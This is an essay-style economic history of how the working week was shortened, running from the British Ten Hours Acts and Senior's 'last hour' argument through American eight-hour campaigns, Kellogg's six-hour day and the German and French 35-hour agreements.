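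*The Times* doubted that many MPs had changed their minds. Opponents had always said that the country could not spare the last two hours of work, and the slump made that hard to argue. In March 1847 only 92 of Manchester's 179 mills were working full time, and the average working day there had fallen to seven hours. The Act cut the legal week for women and young people to 63 hours in July 1847 and 58 in May 1848, according to Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act*.

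The limit had little effect until trade recovered, and then owners got around it. The law capped each person's hours at ten but let owners place them anywhere between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. By giving women and young people their breaks at different times, a mill could always have enough helpers for the men. In 1849 Horner counted 114 mills in his district working such relays, typically from 6 a.m. to 7.30 p.m. The women's ten hours could be spread over the whole period, with breaks too short for those who lived far away to go home. Inspectors could hardly ever prove that anyone had worked more than ten hours.

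Horner prosecuted, but the magistrates in his district were often mill owners, and many refused to convict. The Home Secretary advised inspectors to leave relays alone unless they suspected real overwork. When Horner took a test case to the Court of Exchequer, the judges thought Parliament had probably meant to forbid relays but ruled that its wording did not.

Parliament closed the loophole in 1850 with a compromise. Women and young people could now work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, and had to stop at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. That made ten and a half hours on weekdays and 60 a week, two more than the 1847 Act allowed. Ashley accepted the compromise, and Oastler saw his acceptance as a betrayal. The new rule did not cover children, and 257 mills used them to assist the men after the women had left, until an Act of 1853 ended the practice.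 These Acts never limited adult men's hours directly, and bills to stop the machinery failed in 1853 and 1855.

### The last hour

Senior, a former professor of political economy at Oxford, made the best-known argument against shorter hours in 1837. He imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital, £80,000 in buildings and machinery and £20,000 in cotton and wages. It sold £115,000 of goods a year and ran for an average of eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours, so each half-hour brought in £5,000 a year. The first twenty half-hours replaced the £100,000 of capital, the next paid for wear on the mill, and the last two produced the whole net profit of £10,000. He argued that cutting one hour would therefore destroy the profit, and cutting an hour and a half would leave nothing even for wear.

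In *Senior's 'last hour'*, DeLong (2018) calls Senior's argument an analytical blunder because it treats £100,000 as a fixed cost. In Senior's example, that sum is what the mill spends on cotton and wages in a year, since it spends its £20,000 of working capital and recovers it through sales five times. A mill that runs fewer hours uses less cotton, as some critics pointed out in 1844. If it pays by the piece, as many mills did, its wage bill falls too.

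The 1850 settlement cut the working week from 69 hours to 60, or an hour and a half a day, which makes it an exact test of the argument. The table applies this cut to Senior's mill, with prices and output per hour unchanged. The last column assumes that wages were £30,000 of the £100,000 and that workers kept their full weekly pay.

| £ a year | 69 hours | 60 hours, as Senior reasoned | 60 hours, wages fall with output | 60 hours, full weekly pay |
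|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 115,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cotton and wages | 100,000 | 100,000 | 87,000 | 91,000 |
| Wear on the mill | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Profit | 10,000 | –5,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

So the owner would lose about a fifth of the profit if workers took a proportionate pay cut and about three-fifths if they didn't. Neither loss would ruin the owner, but the second is a good reason to resist a shorter week at full pay. The owner could avoid a loss only by raising prices or increasing output per hour, which would have had to rise 15% to keep weekly output at its old level.

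### What happened to output and wages

Politicians disagreed about whether shorter hours would make people work faster. Peel cited a manufacturer named Greg, whose mill produced one-twelfth less when it ran for eleven hours instead of twelve, which means no gain per hour. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* records a supporter of the bill citing another firm, the Gardiners, which had moved to eleven hours with good results for everyone. Both examples come from speeches by politicians with a stake in the outcome, and neither is a rigorous experiment.

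The English cotton industry kept growing through the 1850s. Senior had expected a ten-hour law to make it "mere matter of history", and in 1837 Horner, who later fought to enforce the law, agreed that the consequences would be fatal. The growth doesn't prove that the shorter day did the industry no harm, since Parliament had also abolished the duty on raw cotton and opened up trade. Employers' behavior is better evidence. In 1855 mill owners formed a national association to fight the factory inspectors, and its rules barred it from trying to change the legal hours of women and children. Hutchins and Harrison suspect that it wanted to repeal the Acts anyway, but it evidently did not think longer hours worth campaigning for in public.

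The effect on wages is harder to isolate. In the autumn of 1847, during a trade slump and soon after the limit fell to 63 hours, some Lancashire owners cut pay by 10%, close to the 9% fall in legal hours. The slump explains the cut better than the law does, because workers in Ashton returned from a failed strike to a seven-hour day, shorter than the law required. The owners also said they would restore the 10% when trade revived.

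Workers seemed more willing to give up wages for shorter hours under a law than under an employer's offer. Greg had proposed an eleven-hour day for eleven and a half hours' pay, which would have raised his workers' hourly pay, and they unanimously refused. When Horner later asked 10,270 men about the ten-hour law, 70% supported it even if it meant lower wages. Peel thought Greg's workers were holding out for a law that would give them full pay, and he may have been right. The difference also fits the idea that people value shorter hours more when everyone gets them, although the two groups were answering different questions at different times.

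### How much the Acts changed

Historians disagree about how much of the fall in hours the Acts caused. Hutchins and Harrison give much of the credit to the inspectors, whose reports shaped the 1844 Act. Peter Bartrip is more sceptical about enforcement. Throndson reports in *A Question of Principle or Degree* that Britain had only four inspectors until the 1860s, with a budget that barely grew after the mid-1840s.

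Economists have questioned the motives behind the 1833 Act and its results. Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that it helped the owners of large steam-powered mills, because it fell harder on rivals who used water power and had to make up time lost to drought. Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that better machinery and rising incomes were already reducing child labour, and that the Act only sped up the decline.

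The relay episode suggests that the ten-hour limit depended at least partly on the law. When trade was good and the law had a gap, some owners ran their mills for twelve hours or more, which they would have had no reason to do if competition or custom had already settled on ten. But Ashley said only a small minority of manufacturers used relays, so the law may have mattered mainly because it stopped that minority from pulling the others back to longer hours.

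### The American ten-hour laws

American workers demanded ten hours long before the British campaign began. Philadelphia's carpenters struck for it in 1791 and lost. An organised movement appeared in New York, Philadelphia and Boston in the 1820s. In Philadelphia it led to the country's first citywide union body, labour newspaper and workingmen's party. In 1835 a general strike in Philadelphia won a ten-hour day for many of the city's trades.

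Skilled craftsmen in a busy city could win a ten-hour day by striking together, but mill workers were in a weaker position. In Lowell, Massachusetts, the mills ran about 74 hours a week. From 1845 Sarah Bagley and the New England Female Labor Reform Association petitioned the state legislature to limit working hours. The legislature held the first official inquiry into working conditions in the United States but took no action.

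Governments found it easier to shorten hours as employers than as lawmakers. In 1840 President Martin Van Buren ordered a ten-hour day for all federal manual workers. New Hampshire in 1847 and Pennsylvania in 1848 then declared ten hours the legal working day for everyone, but both allowed employers and workers to agree on longer hours by contract. An employer could make such a contract a condition of the job. Whaples concludes that these laws had little effect, which is consistent with the surveys' average factory week of between 65 and 69 hours in 1850.

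The first enforceable American limit on working hours was a Massachusetts law of 1874, which covered only women and did not take full effect until 1879. By then the national factory average was already about 61 hours a week, so the law mostly shortened hours at employers that had been slower to cut them. Massachusetts later lowered the limit.

The federal structure probably accounts for some of the delay. Parliament could bind every British mill at once, while a state that acted alone exposed its mills to competition from mills in other states, just as a firm that acted alone was exposed to its competitors.

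### How long it took

| | First organised demand | First ten-hour law | Enforceable limit | Demand to law | Law to enforceable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textile mills | 1830 | 1847 | 1850–53 | 17 years | 3–6 years |
| United States, first state to act | about 1825 | 1847 | 1874–79 | 22 years | 27–32 years |
| Massachusetts mills | 1845 | 1874 | 1879 | 29 years | 5 years |

The starting dates are debatable. Britain took 29 years to pass a law, counting from the spinners' petition of 1818, and the United States took 56, counting from the carpenters' strike of 1791. The time between passing a law and making it work is better documented, and it depended on how the law was written. Britain already had inspectors and needed only to specify when the working day started and ended. New Hampshire and Pennsylvania let any contract override the limit, so inspection could not have made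 their laws work.

Actual hours had moved by different amounts before each law:

| Law | Limit | Hours beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1833 | 69 a week for under-18s | Usually 11 to 12 a day |
| Britain, 1847 | 58 a week for women and young people from 1848 | Up to 69 a week in normal trade, about 7 or 8 a day around Manchester in the slump |
| New Hampshire, 1847, and Pennsylvania, 1848 | 10 a day unless a contract said otherwise | 65 to 69 a week in factories nationally |
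| Massachusetts, 1874 | 10 a day for women | 61 to 63 a week in factories nationally |

Only the British law of 1847 and its successors forced a large cut in normal hours, and the slump at first hid most of the cost. The Massachusetts law required only a small cut at the average factory, where hours had already fallen most of the way to ten a day.

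## The eight-hour day, the five-day week and the failed thirty-hour bill

American campaigners started asking for an eight-hour day in 1865, nine years before any state had an enforceable ten-hour law. It took until 1919 for about half of factory workers to have a week of 48 hours or less, and by then much of Europe was adopting the same limit. The week fell again in the 1930s, from about 50 hours to 40. The Senate passed a bill for a thirty-hour week in 1933, but it never became law.

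### Laws that employers could sign away

The campaign began in Boston, and Grand Eight Hours Leagues spread around the country in 1865 and 1866. Ira Steward, its leading thinker, argued that shorter hours would raise pay. He thought workers with more free time would want to buy more, so they would insist on higher wages, and their spending would end unemployment. In 1866 the movement's leaders called the first national meeting to unite workers from different trades.

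Eight states responded with eight-hour laws, but Whaples notes that all of them let employers and workers agree to longer days, the same loophole that had undone the early ten-hour laws. A general strike in Chicago ended in riots and martial law. Hours fell in only a few places, and by the end of the decade the campaigners had largely given up on legislation.

In 1884 a small federation of unions declared that from 1 May 1886 workers would stop work after eight hours. It had no way to enforce this, but unskilled workers were joining the larger Knights of Labor in record numbers and hoped it would win them the shorter day. Terence Powderly, who led the Knights, tried to stop the strike. He thought low-paid workers wanted shorter hours only if they kept their daily pay, and that employers would not agree to that. Ten hours' pay for eight hours' work meant a 25% rise in hourly pay. Some strikers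 would have accepted eight hours' pay.

The strikers also faced a weak economy. Unemployment had been close to 13% in 1884 and 1885, according to Verso's *Haymarket and Its Context (Part 1)*. During the strikes, a bomb killed police officers at an eight-hour rally in Haymarket Square in Chicago, and nine strikers died when the authorities broke up pickets near Milwaukee. Public opinion turned against the movement. Even so, the strikes shortened the week for about 200,000 industrial workers.

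The American Federation of Labor (AFL) replaced the Knights as the country's strongest union body and tried a narrower approach. It planned to choose one trade a year and tax the other unions to build a strike fund. The carpenters went first, on 1 May 1890, and nearly 100,000 workers won an eight-hour day. Building firms mostly compete with others in the same town, so a strong local union could get all of them to shorten hours at once. The miners were due to go next but pulled out at the last moment, according to *Economic essays*, and the AFL dropped the plan. In 1907 its president, Samuel Gompers, reported that just over two dozen crafts had an eight-hour day, mostly in building, printing and mining. The printers' union alone had spent $4 million to get it.

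### What the courts allowed

Enforceable limits spread slowly, and most of them covered women. Massachusetts cut its legal maximum for women from 60 hours a week to 58 in 1892, 56 in 1908 and 54 in 1911. Limits on men's hours had to survive the Supreme Court, which held that the Constitution protected a worker's freedom to make a contract unless the state had a good reason to interfere:

- In *Holden v. Hardy* (1898) the Court upheld an eight-hour day for Utah's miners and smelters because the work was dangerous.
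- In *Lochner v. New York* (1905) it struck down a ten-hour day for bakers, whose death rates were only slightly above average.
- In *Muller v. Oregon* (1908) it upheld a limit on women's hours, after the lawyer Louis Brandeis and the researcher Josephine Goldmark submitted evidence that long hours damaged health.
- In *Bunting v. Oregon* (1917) it upheld a law that made employers pay overtime to men who worked long hours, and so seemed to abandon the reasoning in *Lochner*.

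State laws covered only about 4% of employees in 1900 and 12% in 1920. Their average limit in 1920 was 56.7 hours a week, well above the hours most factories worked by then, so they can't directly explain much of the fall to 48 hours.

Legal limits on women's hours did matter in some places. Whaples (1990) reports in *Winning the Eight-Hour Day, 1909–1919* that in New England textile cities such as Fall River, Massachusetts, 90.1% of workers in 1914 had a week of exactly 54 hours, the legal maximum for women. By 1919 the maximum was 48 hours, and 97.2% of workers had a 48-hour week. As in the British mills, the limit on women's hours set the men's hours too.

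### The war and the basic eight-hour day

The federal government had more freedom to act where it was the customer or where a strike threatened the whole country. From 1912 every federal contract had to include an eight-hour clause, which became important when the government began buying war supplies. In 1916, after railway workers threatened a national strike, Congress passed the Adamson Act, which gave them a "basic" eight-hour day.

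A basic eight-hour day is a rule about pay. The employer pays the normal rate for the first eight hours and more, usually time and a half, after that. A man who earned $4 for ten hours, or 40 cents an hour, would at the same hourly rate get $3.20 for the first eight hours and $1.20 for the other two, or $4.40 in all. Employers complained that unions wanted the rule as a pay rise, and sometimes they were probably right. But the rule also made the ninth hour more expensive than the eighth, so a firm that could hire more people had a reason to stop at eight.

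After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, few people were out of work and immigration had collapsed, so employers had to compete for staff. The National War Labor Board, which the government set up to settle labor disputes, nearly always awarded the basic eight-hour day when hours were at issue. Its 384 awards covered about 600,000 manufacturing workers, but Whaples estimates that they accounted for only about 3.4% of the fall in hours. He measured the effect in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, which had about a tenth of the covered workers, and multiplied it by ten. The estimate is rough and leaves out firms that cut hours because they expected to lose a case.

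The factory week shortened by about four hours between 1914 and 1919, compared with less than two in the previous five years.

Steel was the main exception. Blast-furnace workers typically worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for a total of 84 hours, and a strike that began in September 1919 failed to change this. In 1923 US Steel cut the day to eight hours. President Warren Harding had pressed the company to do this, but Whaples cites research suggesting that new restrictions on immigration explain the timing, because immigrants had been the most willing to work such long hours.

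### Europe in 1918 and 1919

Several European countries cut hours by law around the end of the war. Russia's Bolshevik government decreed an eight-hour day in 1917, Germany's revolutionary government did so in November 1918, and France passed a law in April 1919. In late 1919 the International Labour Organization, which the peace treaty had created, held its first conference and adopted a convention limiting industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. The convention bound only the countries that ratified it, and neither Britain nor the United States did. Because many of the European cuts came before it, the convention mostly confirmed an existing standard.

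Denmark made the same change by collective agreement. Gunnesmo and Hansen (2025) estimate in *Labor-Market Effects of Introducing the 8-Hour Workday* that the average working day in Danish crafts and industry was about 9.5 hours before 1919. Inflation had wiped out the recent pay rises of Copenhagen's bricklayers, and in April 1918 they began leaving early on Saturdays. Fines for the walkouts bankrupted their union, but other trades took up the demand for shorter hours.

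In January 1919 the national federations of unions and employers agreed to cut ten-hour days to nine and shorter days to between eight and nine, with compensation for the lost pay. Workers wanted eight hours for everyone at once, so the federations met again and agreed to that in May, without further compensation. The share of unionised workers with an eight-hour day or less rose from about 5% in 1918 to 95% on 1 January 1920. The change took 21 months from the first Saturday walkouts. The agreement did not cover farm workers, who waited another thirty years for any cut in hours.

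Weekly hours fell by 12 for some Danish workers and by much less for others, so Gunnesmo and Hansen could compare pay and jobs across more than 60 occupational groups. In Copenhagen, hourly pay rose by about 0.4% for each 1% cut in hours, so weekly earnings fell by about 0.6%. In the provinces they found no rise in hourly pay. At those rates, a cut from 60 hours to 48 would have reduced a worker's weekly pay by about 12% in Copenhagen and 20% elsewhere, compared with someone whose hours had not changed. The difference may be because unions were stronger in the capital, but the provincial figures combine many local labour markets and could miss some pay rises.

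Employers hired more people in the occupations with larger cuts in hours, and the new hires in Copenhagen were mainly unskilled workers and women. The estimates are too imprecise to tell whether they replaced all the lost hours. In Sweden, where the law required full compensation, Gunnesmo and Hansen cite a study that found fewer jobs in manufacturing exposed to foreign trade and more in the rest. That study covers only four sectors, so it is weaker evidence than the Danish comparison. Still, it makes sense that a shorter week at full pay would cost more jobs where firms can't raise their prices.

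In 1922, during the recession that followed, Danish employers demanded a 15% pay cut and an end to the eight-hour agreement. After long disputes in several industries, pay fell but the eight-hour day survived. A standard week seems to be harder to undo than a pay rise, as the threshold model predicts.

### Prosperity or pressure

Whaples tried to measure what had shortened the American week in these years, using data on 274 cities and 118 industries. He related the length of the week to wages, union strength, laws, immigration, technology and many other characteristics. The table gives the share of the decline he attributed to each factor and converts it to hours, assuming that the shares apply to the fall between 1914 and 1919.

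| Cause | Share of the fall | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Economic expansion and the higher wages it brought | About half | 2.1 |
| Lower immigration | About a fifth | 0.9 |
| Stronger unions | About a seventh | 0.6 |
| Everything else, including laws and electrification | About a sixth | 0.7 |

The first two rows describe a shortage of workers and together account for about 70% of the fall. In his doctoral dissertation, *The shortening of the American work week*, Whaples (1990) concludes that a tight labour market was the main cause and that government, unions and technology played smaller roles.

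These shares are less exact than they look. In a later article for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, Whaples attributes under 10% of the fall in hours to unions and strikes. He also attributes about 30% to electrification when he looks at industries instead of cities. Factory owners with their own steam engines had reason to run them for as many hours as possible, but those who bought electricity had less money tied up in machinery and could more easily close early. Adding this 30% to the half and the fifth in the table would explain the entire fall and leave nothing for unions or laws, so the city and industry estimates must overlap and can't be added together.

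The role of wages is also uncertain. Real wages rose by more than 18% between 1914 and 1919. Whaples finds that in 1919, cities with 1% higher wages had working weeks 0.05% to 0.13% shorter. At that rate, the wage rise would explain only between a tenth and a little over a quarter of the fall in hours. Whaples credits economic expansion with half of the fall, so the rest of that half must have come from other effects, such as new kinds of workers entering factories, or from a response to rising wages that a comparison of cities in a single year doesn't capture.

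Roediger and Foner, in *Our Own Time*, give much more weight to workers' campaigns. They argue that the length of the working day was the central issue for American labour in its most active periods, and that it brought together workers of different crafts, sexes and ethnic groups. Critics reply that workers often disagreed about how long the day should be, and the strikers of 1886 did. Still, rising wages can explain why people wanted a week shorter than 55 hours, but not why so many employers moved to the same number, 48. Campaigners had been asking for an eight-hour day for fifty years, so it was the obvious figure for a union to demand or a labour board to award.

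The effects of unions and a tight labour market are hard to separate because each affects the other. A union has more power when employers can't find replacements, so some of the gains that unions won were due to the shortage of workers. That would make Whaples's estimate of the unions' effect too high. But employers also cut hours to keep unions out, which his data don't show, and that would make the estimate too low. He acknowledges both problems.

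A rough comparison with other periods suggests that a large cut in hours needed both organised workers and scarce labour. In 1886 workers organised on a large scale while jobs were scarce, and they mostly failed. In the 1920s output per hour rose and immigration was low, but unions were weak, and the factory week stayed at about 50 hours. US Steel is a counterexample, since it cut hours four years after defeating the strikers. The historian Benjamin Hunnicutt explains the 1920s differently, arguing that advertising taught workers to want more goods instead of more time. Workers with a 48-hour week may also have been close to the hours they wanted.

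Most economic historians side with Whaples. Whaples (1995), in *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians*, sent a questionnaire to 178 randomly chosen members of the Economic History Association. It asked whether the fall in the factory week before the Depression was "primarily due" to each of two causes:

| Primary cause | Respondents | Agree | Agree with provisos | Disagree |
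|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and higher wages | Economists | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| | Historians | 63% | 19% | 19% |
| Labour unions | Economists | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| | Historians | 6% | 32% | 62% |

The question covers the whole decline from about 70 hours a week, and most of that decline came before 1914, when few workers belonged to unions. Someone could reject unions as its primary cause and still think unions determined when the eight-hour day arrived. That timing matters more for forecasting the next reduction in hours.

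### Saturdays off and Henry Ford

Once the week was down to about 50 hours, campaigners asked for time off on Saturdays instead of a shorter day. The pressure was strongest in industries with many Jewish workers, whose day of rest is Saturday. In the United States, 32 large establishments had a five-day week by 1920, and at least 262 had one by 1927. About 400,000 workers had a five-day week, more than half of them at Ford.

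Ford took more than four years to make the change. Edsel Ford, the company's president and Henry Ford's son, announced the plan in March 1922. According to the Library of Congress' *40 Hours, 5 Days* (2024), he said the company could keep its output in a 40-hour week with more machinery and 3,000 more men. The minimum wage would stay at $6 a day, and workers would lose at least half a day's pay, according to the Literary Digest's *Henry Ford's Five-Day Week* (1922).

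When Henry Ford announced the five-day week for all plants in September 1926, he promised workers at least their six-day pay, according to a wire report, *Five-Day Week*. Cutting the week from 48 hours to 40 without cutting weekly pay requires a 20% rise in hourly pay. A hostile newspaper editorial, *Another Ford Fallacy*, replied that the plants had already been on five days for about six months and that only a few employees had received raises, all of them small. Some departments had been on five days since at least July. The editorial's claim about pay rested on "inside information" from Detroit, so it is not strong evidence, but Ford's promise doesn't prove that workers got the money either.

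Many other employers objected that shortening the week below about 48 hours no longer made people more productive. Ford's example also spread slowly. In 1929, three years after the announcement, the average factory week was hardly shorter than in 1919. The five-day week became normal only after the Depression left most factories with too little work to fill six days.

### The thirty-hour bill

By 1932 about half of American employers had shortened hours, mostly to avoid more layoffs. President Herbert Hoover encouraged this work-sharing, and his committee, assessing its own work, estimated that the practice had saved three to five million jobs. Philip Foner regarded work-sharing as a way for employers to cut wages, and many workers did earn less because their hours fell while their hourly rate stayed the same.

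Hugo Black, a Democratic senator from Alabama, wanted to make work-sharing compulsory. His bill of December 1932 would have banned goods from interstate and foreign trade if anyone at the factory worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. The AFL had drafted it, and Black hoped it would create six million jobs, according to Sagert's *Thirty-Hour Week*. The Senate passed it by 53 votes to 30 on 6 April 1933, about a month after Franklin Roosevelt became president.

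The bill would have cut the full-time week much more drastically than the eight-hour day did. Going from 50 hours to 30 on the same weekly pay would have required a 67% rise in hourly pay, compared with 25% for going from 60 to 48. But factory workers averaged 34.4 hours in 1934, so a 30-hour limit would have cut the week they actually worked by only about 13%. The British ten-hour law of 1847 also came during a slump.

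Roosevelt dropped the bill for several reasons. Kidd reports in *Black Thirty-Hour Bill* that Roosevelt thought the limit too rigid and dismissed the proposal as a "one paragraph bill" that would not bring recovery. Whaples adds that Roosevelt disliked a clause banning imports made by people who worked more than thirty hours a week, and that businesses had convinced him such a law could be disastrous.

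Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary, objected mainly to what the bill left out. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), she recalled that it set an absolute limit of thirty hours for everybody but no minimum wage, so nothing would have stopped weekly pay from falling with hours. She expected the building trades, which had spent years raising their rates, to revolt. The bill also made no allowance for industries that can't stop on a schedule, and elsewhere in the transcript she remembered telling an audience that nobody had yet invented a "six hour cow".

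By Perkins's account, Roosevelt agreed and sent her to talk Black out of the bill. She failed, and Black stopped pressing for it only when the administration had an alternative to offer, the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, under which each industry would write its own code of hours and pay. Perkins was describing her own role long afterwards, but Kidd also says the Senate vote pushed the administration to write a broader recovery law.

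The codes cut hours much less than the thirty-hour bill would have. The head of the National Recovery Administration had planned a 35-hour week for every industry, but about half of the workers covered got a 40-hour week and nearly 40% got a longer one. Hunnicutt argues that this was an implicit bargain in which unions gave up the thirty-hour bill in return for a legal right to organise, and businesses accepted the codes because they feared a thirty-hour week more. Most historians explain the Act differently. But even if there was no bargain, the threat of a thirty-hour week probably made employers more willing to accept forty hours.

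The Supreme Court struck down the codes in May 1935. That August, the Senate voted 61 to 23 against an amendment that would have revived Black's bill (Voteview, 1935). The thirty-hour week had lost its Senate majority in a little over two years. Unemployment was still very high, but the panic of early 1933 had passed and unions had other laws to defend.

### Forty hours becomes the law

Without the codes, some employers went back to longer hours. In 1935 about 40% of government contractors cut pay below the old standards and lengthened hours beyond them, according to Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*. In 1936 Congress required most federal contractors to keep to an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week. A general law had to wait until the Supreme Court upheld a state minimum wage in March 1937, which suggested that federal labour standards might survive too.

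Roosevelt sent Congress a bill in May 1937, and it took 13 months to pass. The Senate approved it that July, but Republicans and Southern Democrats blocked a vote in the House. Many Southerners feared that their region would lose its advantage in cheap labour. The unions were also divided. Some leaders worried that government boards would decide matters they wanted to bargain over themselves, and in December the AFL backed a rival version. In the confusion the House sent the bill back to committee by 218 votes to 198. Samuel (2000) concludes in *Troubled passage* that opposition within the labour movement prolonged the process. The bill recovered after supporters of Roosevelt's programme won two Senate primaries in the South, and he signed it on 25 June 1938.

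The Fair Labor Standards Act allowed long weeks but required employers to pay time and a half for hours above 44 a week in the first year, 42 in the second and 40 from October 1940. At first it covered industries with only about a fifth of the labour force. The penalty was also fairly small, since a firm that kept its staff on 48 hours would pay each of them for 52, which raised the average cost of an hour by about 8%.

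Like the Massachusetts law of 1874, the Fair Labor Standards Act arrived after most of the change had happened. The average factory week in 1940 was 37.6 hours, already below the new 40-hour threshold. The law's larger effect may have come later. Factory hours rose to about 44 during the Second World War, but by 1947 they had fallen back to 39.2, well below the 48 or 50 of the 1920s. Jobs were plentiful by then, so the slump could no longer have been keeping hours down. The overtime rule probably helped, but unions were also much stronger than in the 1920s, and workers may have become used to having Saturdays off.

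### Kellogg's six-hour day

Kellogg, the cereal company in Battle Creek, Michigan, is the best-known employer to have tried a six-hour day. In December 1930 it replaced three eight-hour shifts with four six-hour shifts to create jobs in the Depression. The plant ran around the clock before and after the change, so shorter shifts left no machinery idle, though they would have in Nassau Senior's cotton mill. The company also saved the cost of meal breaks and a large cafeteria.

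Best (1933), in *A Study of a Change from 8 to 6 Hours of Work*, examined the results for the US Department of Labor without naming the company. The number of women on the payroll rose 39%, from 298 to 415. Their hourly pay rose 12.5% at the start and by the same amount a year later, a total of 25%, but they needed 33% to earn as much in six hours as they had in eight. Of the 196 women whose pay Best could compare, 77% earned less in April 1932 than before the change, and most of these had lost between 10% and 20%. The payroll records contradict the Context Institute's claim that total pay was back at the eight-hour level from the second year.

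Of the 249 women who had worked both schedules and stated a preference, 77% preferred the six-hour day, mainly because it gave them more time for their homes or for leisure. Those who preferred eight hours usually cited the lower earnings on the shorter shift. Only a quarter said they were less tired, perhaps because the six-hour shift had no lunch break. The interviews took place during the worst of the Depression, when keeping any job was a relief, so they may overstate how popular the six-hour day would have been in normal times.

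During the Second World War the company moved to a 48-hour week. In 1946 its workers voted on whether to return to six-hour shifts, and Hunnicutt (1992), in *Kellogg's Six-Hour Day*, gives the results:

| | For six hours | For eight hours | Share for six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 619 | 93 | 87% |
| Men | 858 | 347 | 71% |
| Total | 1,477 | 440 | 77% |

Support then fell department by department. By 1957 most departments had voted for eight hours, and only about a quarter of the workforce, mostly women, still had the shorter shift. Workers told Hunnicutt that they needed the extra money to buy consumer goods and keep up with their neighbours. Some men also said that they got on their wives' nerves at home. Both reasons fit the evidence that free time is worth less when few other people have it. Health insurance and other fixed costs per employee also gave the company a reason to prefer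 fewer people working longer hours.

Hunnicutt puts more of the blame on the company. Its managers had once promoted the six-hour day as progress, but after the war they turned against it and encouraged staff to find fulfilment in work. Six-hour departments increasingly became a place for women, older men and disabled workers. In late 1984 the company offered the remaining six-hour workers incentives to vote for eight hours. Socialist Viewpoint, a partisan paper that draws on Hunnicutt's research, reports that the company also threatened to leave Battle Creek if they refused. The workers accepted, and the six-hour day ended in 1985.

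The final vote is therefore poor evidence of what the workers wanted. The votes of the 1950s are better evidence, and they suggest that a workforce can like a shorter week and still give it up over a decade if pay depends on hours and nearby employers keep a longer one.

### How long each change took

The length of the wait depends heavily on whether one counts from the first demand or from when hours began to fall quickly. For the five-day week, the table starts with Ford's 1922 plan because the first demand has no clear date.

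| Change | First demand or plan | In place | Total wait | Period of rapid change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour day in US factories | 1865 | About 1919 | 54 years | 1914–19 |
| Eight-hour day for US carpenters | 1886 | 1890 | 4 years | 1890 |
| Eight-hour day in Danish industry | About 1890 | 1920 | About 30 years | 1919 |
| Eight-hour day at US Steel | 1919 | 1923 | 4 years | 1923 |
| Five-day, 40-hour week in the US | 1922 | 1940 | 18 years | 1933–35 |
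| Thirty-hour week in the US | 1932 | Never | 94 years so far | None |

The national changes took between 18 and 54 years, and each included a cut of several hours within five years or less. In American factories, the rapid cut of 1914–19 was less than half of the total fall, because the week had already shortened by more than five hours since 1870. The four-year waits at US Steel and among the carpenters are both counted from a failed strike, but there had been calls for an eight-hour day in their trades since the 1860s. The thirty-hour week is the only entry that failed, and leaving it out would make shorter weeks look more certain than they were. Its supporters had a majority in the Senate, but only for about two years.

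## Laws and agreements that have shortened the week since 1980

The American overtime threshold has stayed at 40 hours since 1940, so the modern evidence on shortening the week comes from other countries, which have used laws and collective agreements. The laws lower statutory hours, usually in stages and often later for small firms. They rarely ban longer weeks, so employers can still pay for overtime. In the agreements, a union and an employers' federation set a shorter standard week for a whole industry and normally fix the dates years ahead.

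### German metalworkers go from 40 hours to 35

By the mid-1970s most West German industries had a 40-hour week and six weeks' holiday. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, began campaigning for a shorter week in 1978 and won it after a long strike in 1984, as Hunt (1998) recounts in *Hours Reductions as Work-Sharing*. Metalworkers and printers moved to 38.5 hours in 1985, and metalworkers reached 35 in 1995 after further cuts. Other industries followed. Union settlements covered about 90% of German workers, though only a third belonged to a union.

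In return, employers could vary hours from week to week without paying overtime, as long as the average over several months matched the standard week. Surveys found that few firms used the option.

German industries cut their standard hours at different times, and *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (Hunt, 1999) compares them. Actual hours fell by almost an hour for each hour off the standard week. Hourly pay rose by 2 to 2.4% for each hour cut, relative to industries that made no cut. A rise of 2.5% would have kept monthly pay level, so workers gave up very little pay for their extra free time. The unions had promised that shorter hours would create jobs, but Hunt found that the cuts may have reduced employment by an uncertain amount.

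This history doesn't fit the threshold model well. In a 1989 survey, 13.5% of German workers wanted longer hours for more pay, and only 10.1% wanted shorter hours for less. If the standard week changed only when enough people wanted to trade money for time, it should have stayed at 40 hours. But the union was asking for shorter hours at the same monthly pay, which is much easier to support, and high unemployment gave it a public argument for the demand. Hunt suspects the unions may also have used the campaign to win larger hourly raises than they could have otherwise.

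Some evidence suggests that couples valued the time together. Wives with jobs cut their own week by about 0.2 hours for each hour their husbands' week shortened, although the husbands' pay had hardly changed.

After 1995 IG Metall sought a 32-hour week. Three decades later the metalworkers' standard is still 35 hours, and IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of longer working hours* notes that agreed hours across German industry have barely changed since about 2000. In 2018 the union instead won individual workers a right to reduced full-time hours and the option of taking up to eight days off in place of a bonus.

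### France's laws of 1982 and 1998

France's Socialist government, elected in 1981, wanted a 35-hour week within five years and asked each industry to negotiate. Talks stalled because employers resisted and the three national union federations disagreed among themselves, so in 1982 the government cut the legal week from 40 hours to 39 and added a fifth week of paid holiday. About nine in ten firms kept monthly pay the same.

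Within a year, both supporters and opponents judged the law a failure because unemployment kept rising. Crepon and Kramarz (2002), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39*, compared people who had worked 40 hours or more in March 1981 with people already working 36 to 39. The first group was more likely to lose their jobs over the following year. The one-hour cut caused 2% to 4% of them to lose their jobs, a large effect for a 2.5% reduction in hours. The government had also just raised the minimum wage by 5%, and minimum-wage workers lost the most jobs, so the wage rise may have caused some of the losses.

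France's Socialists returned to power in 1997 and passed a 35-hour law the next year. It took effect in 2000 for firms with more than about 20 workers and in 2002 for smaller ones. Going from 39 hours to 35 on the same weekly pay raises hourly pay by 11.4%, and the government offset part of the cost by cutting payroll taxes on low wages.

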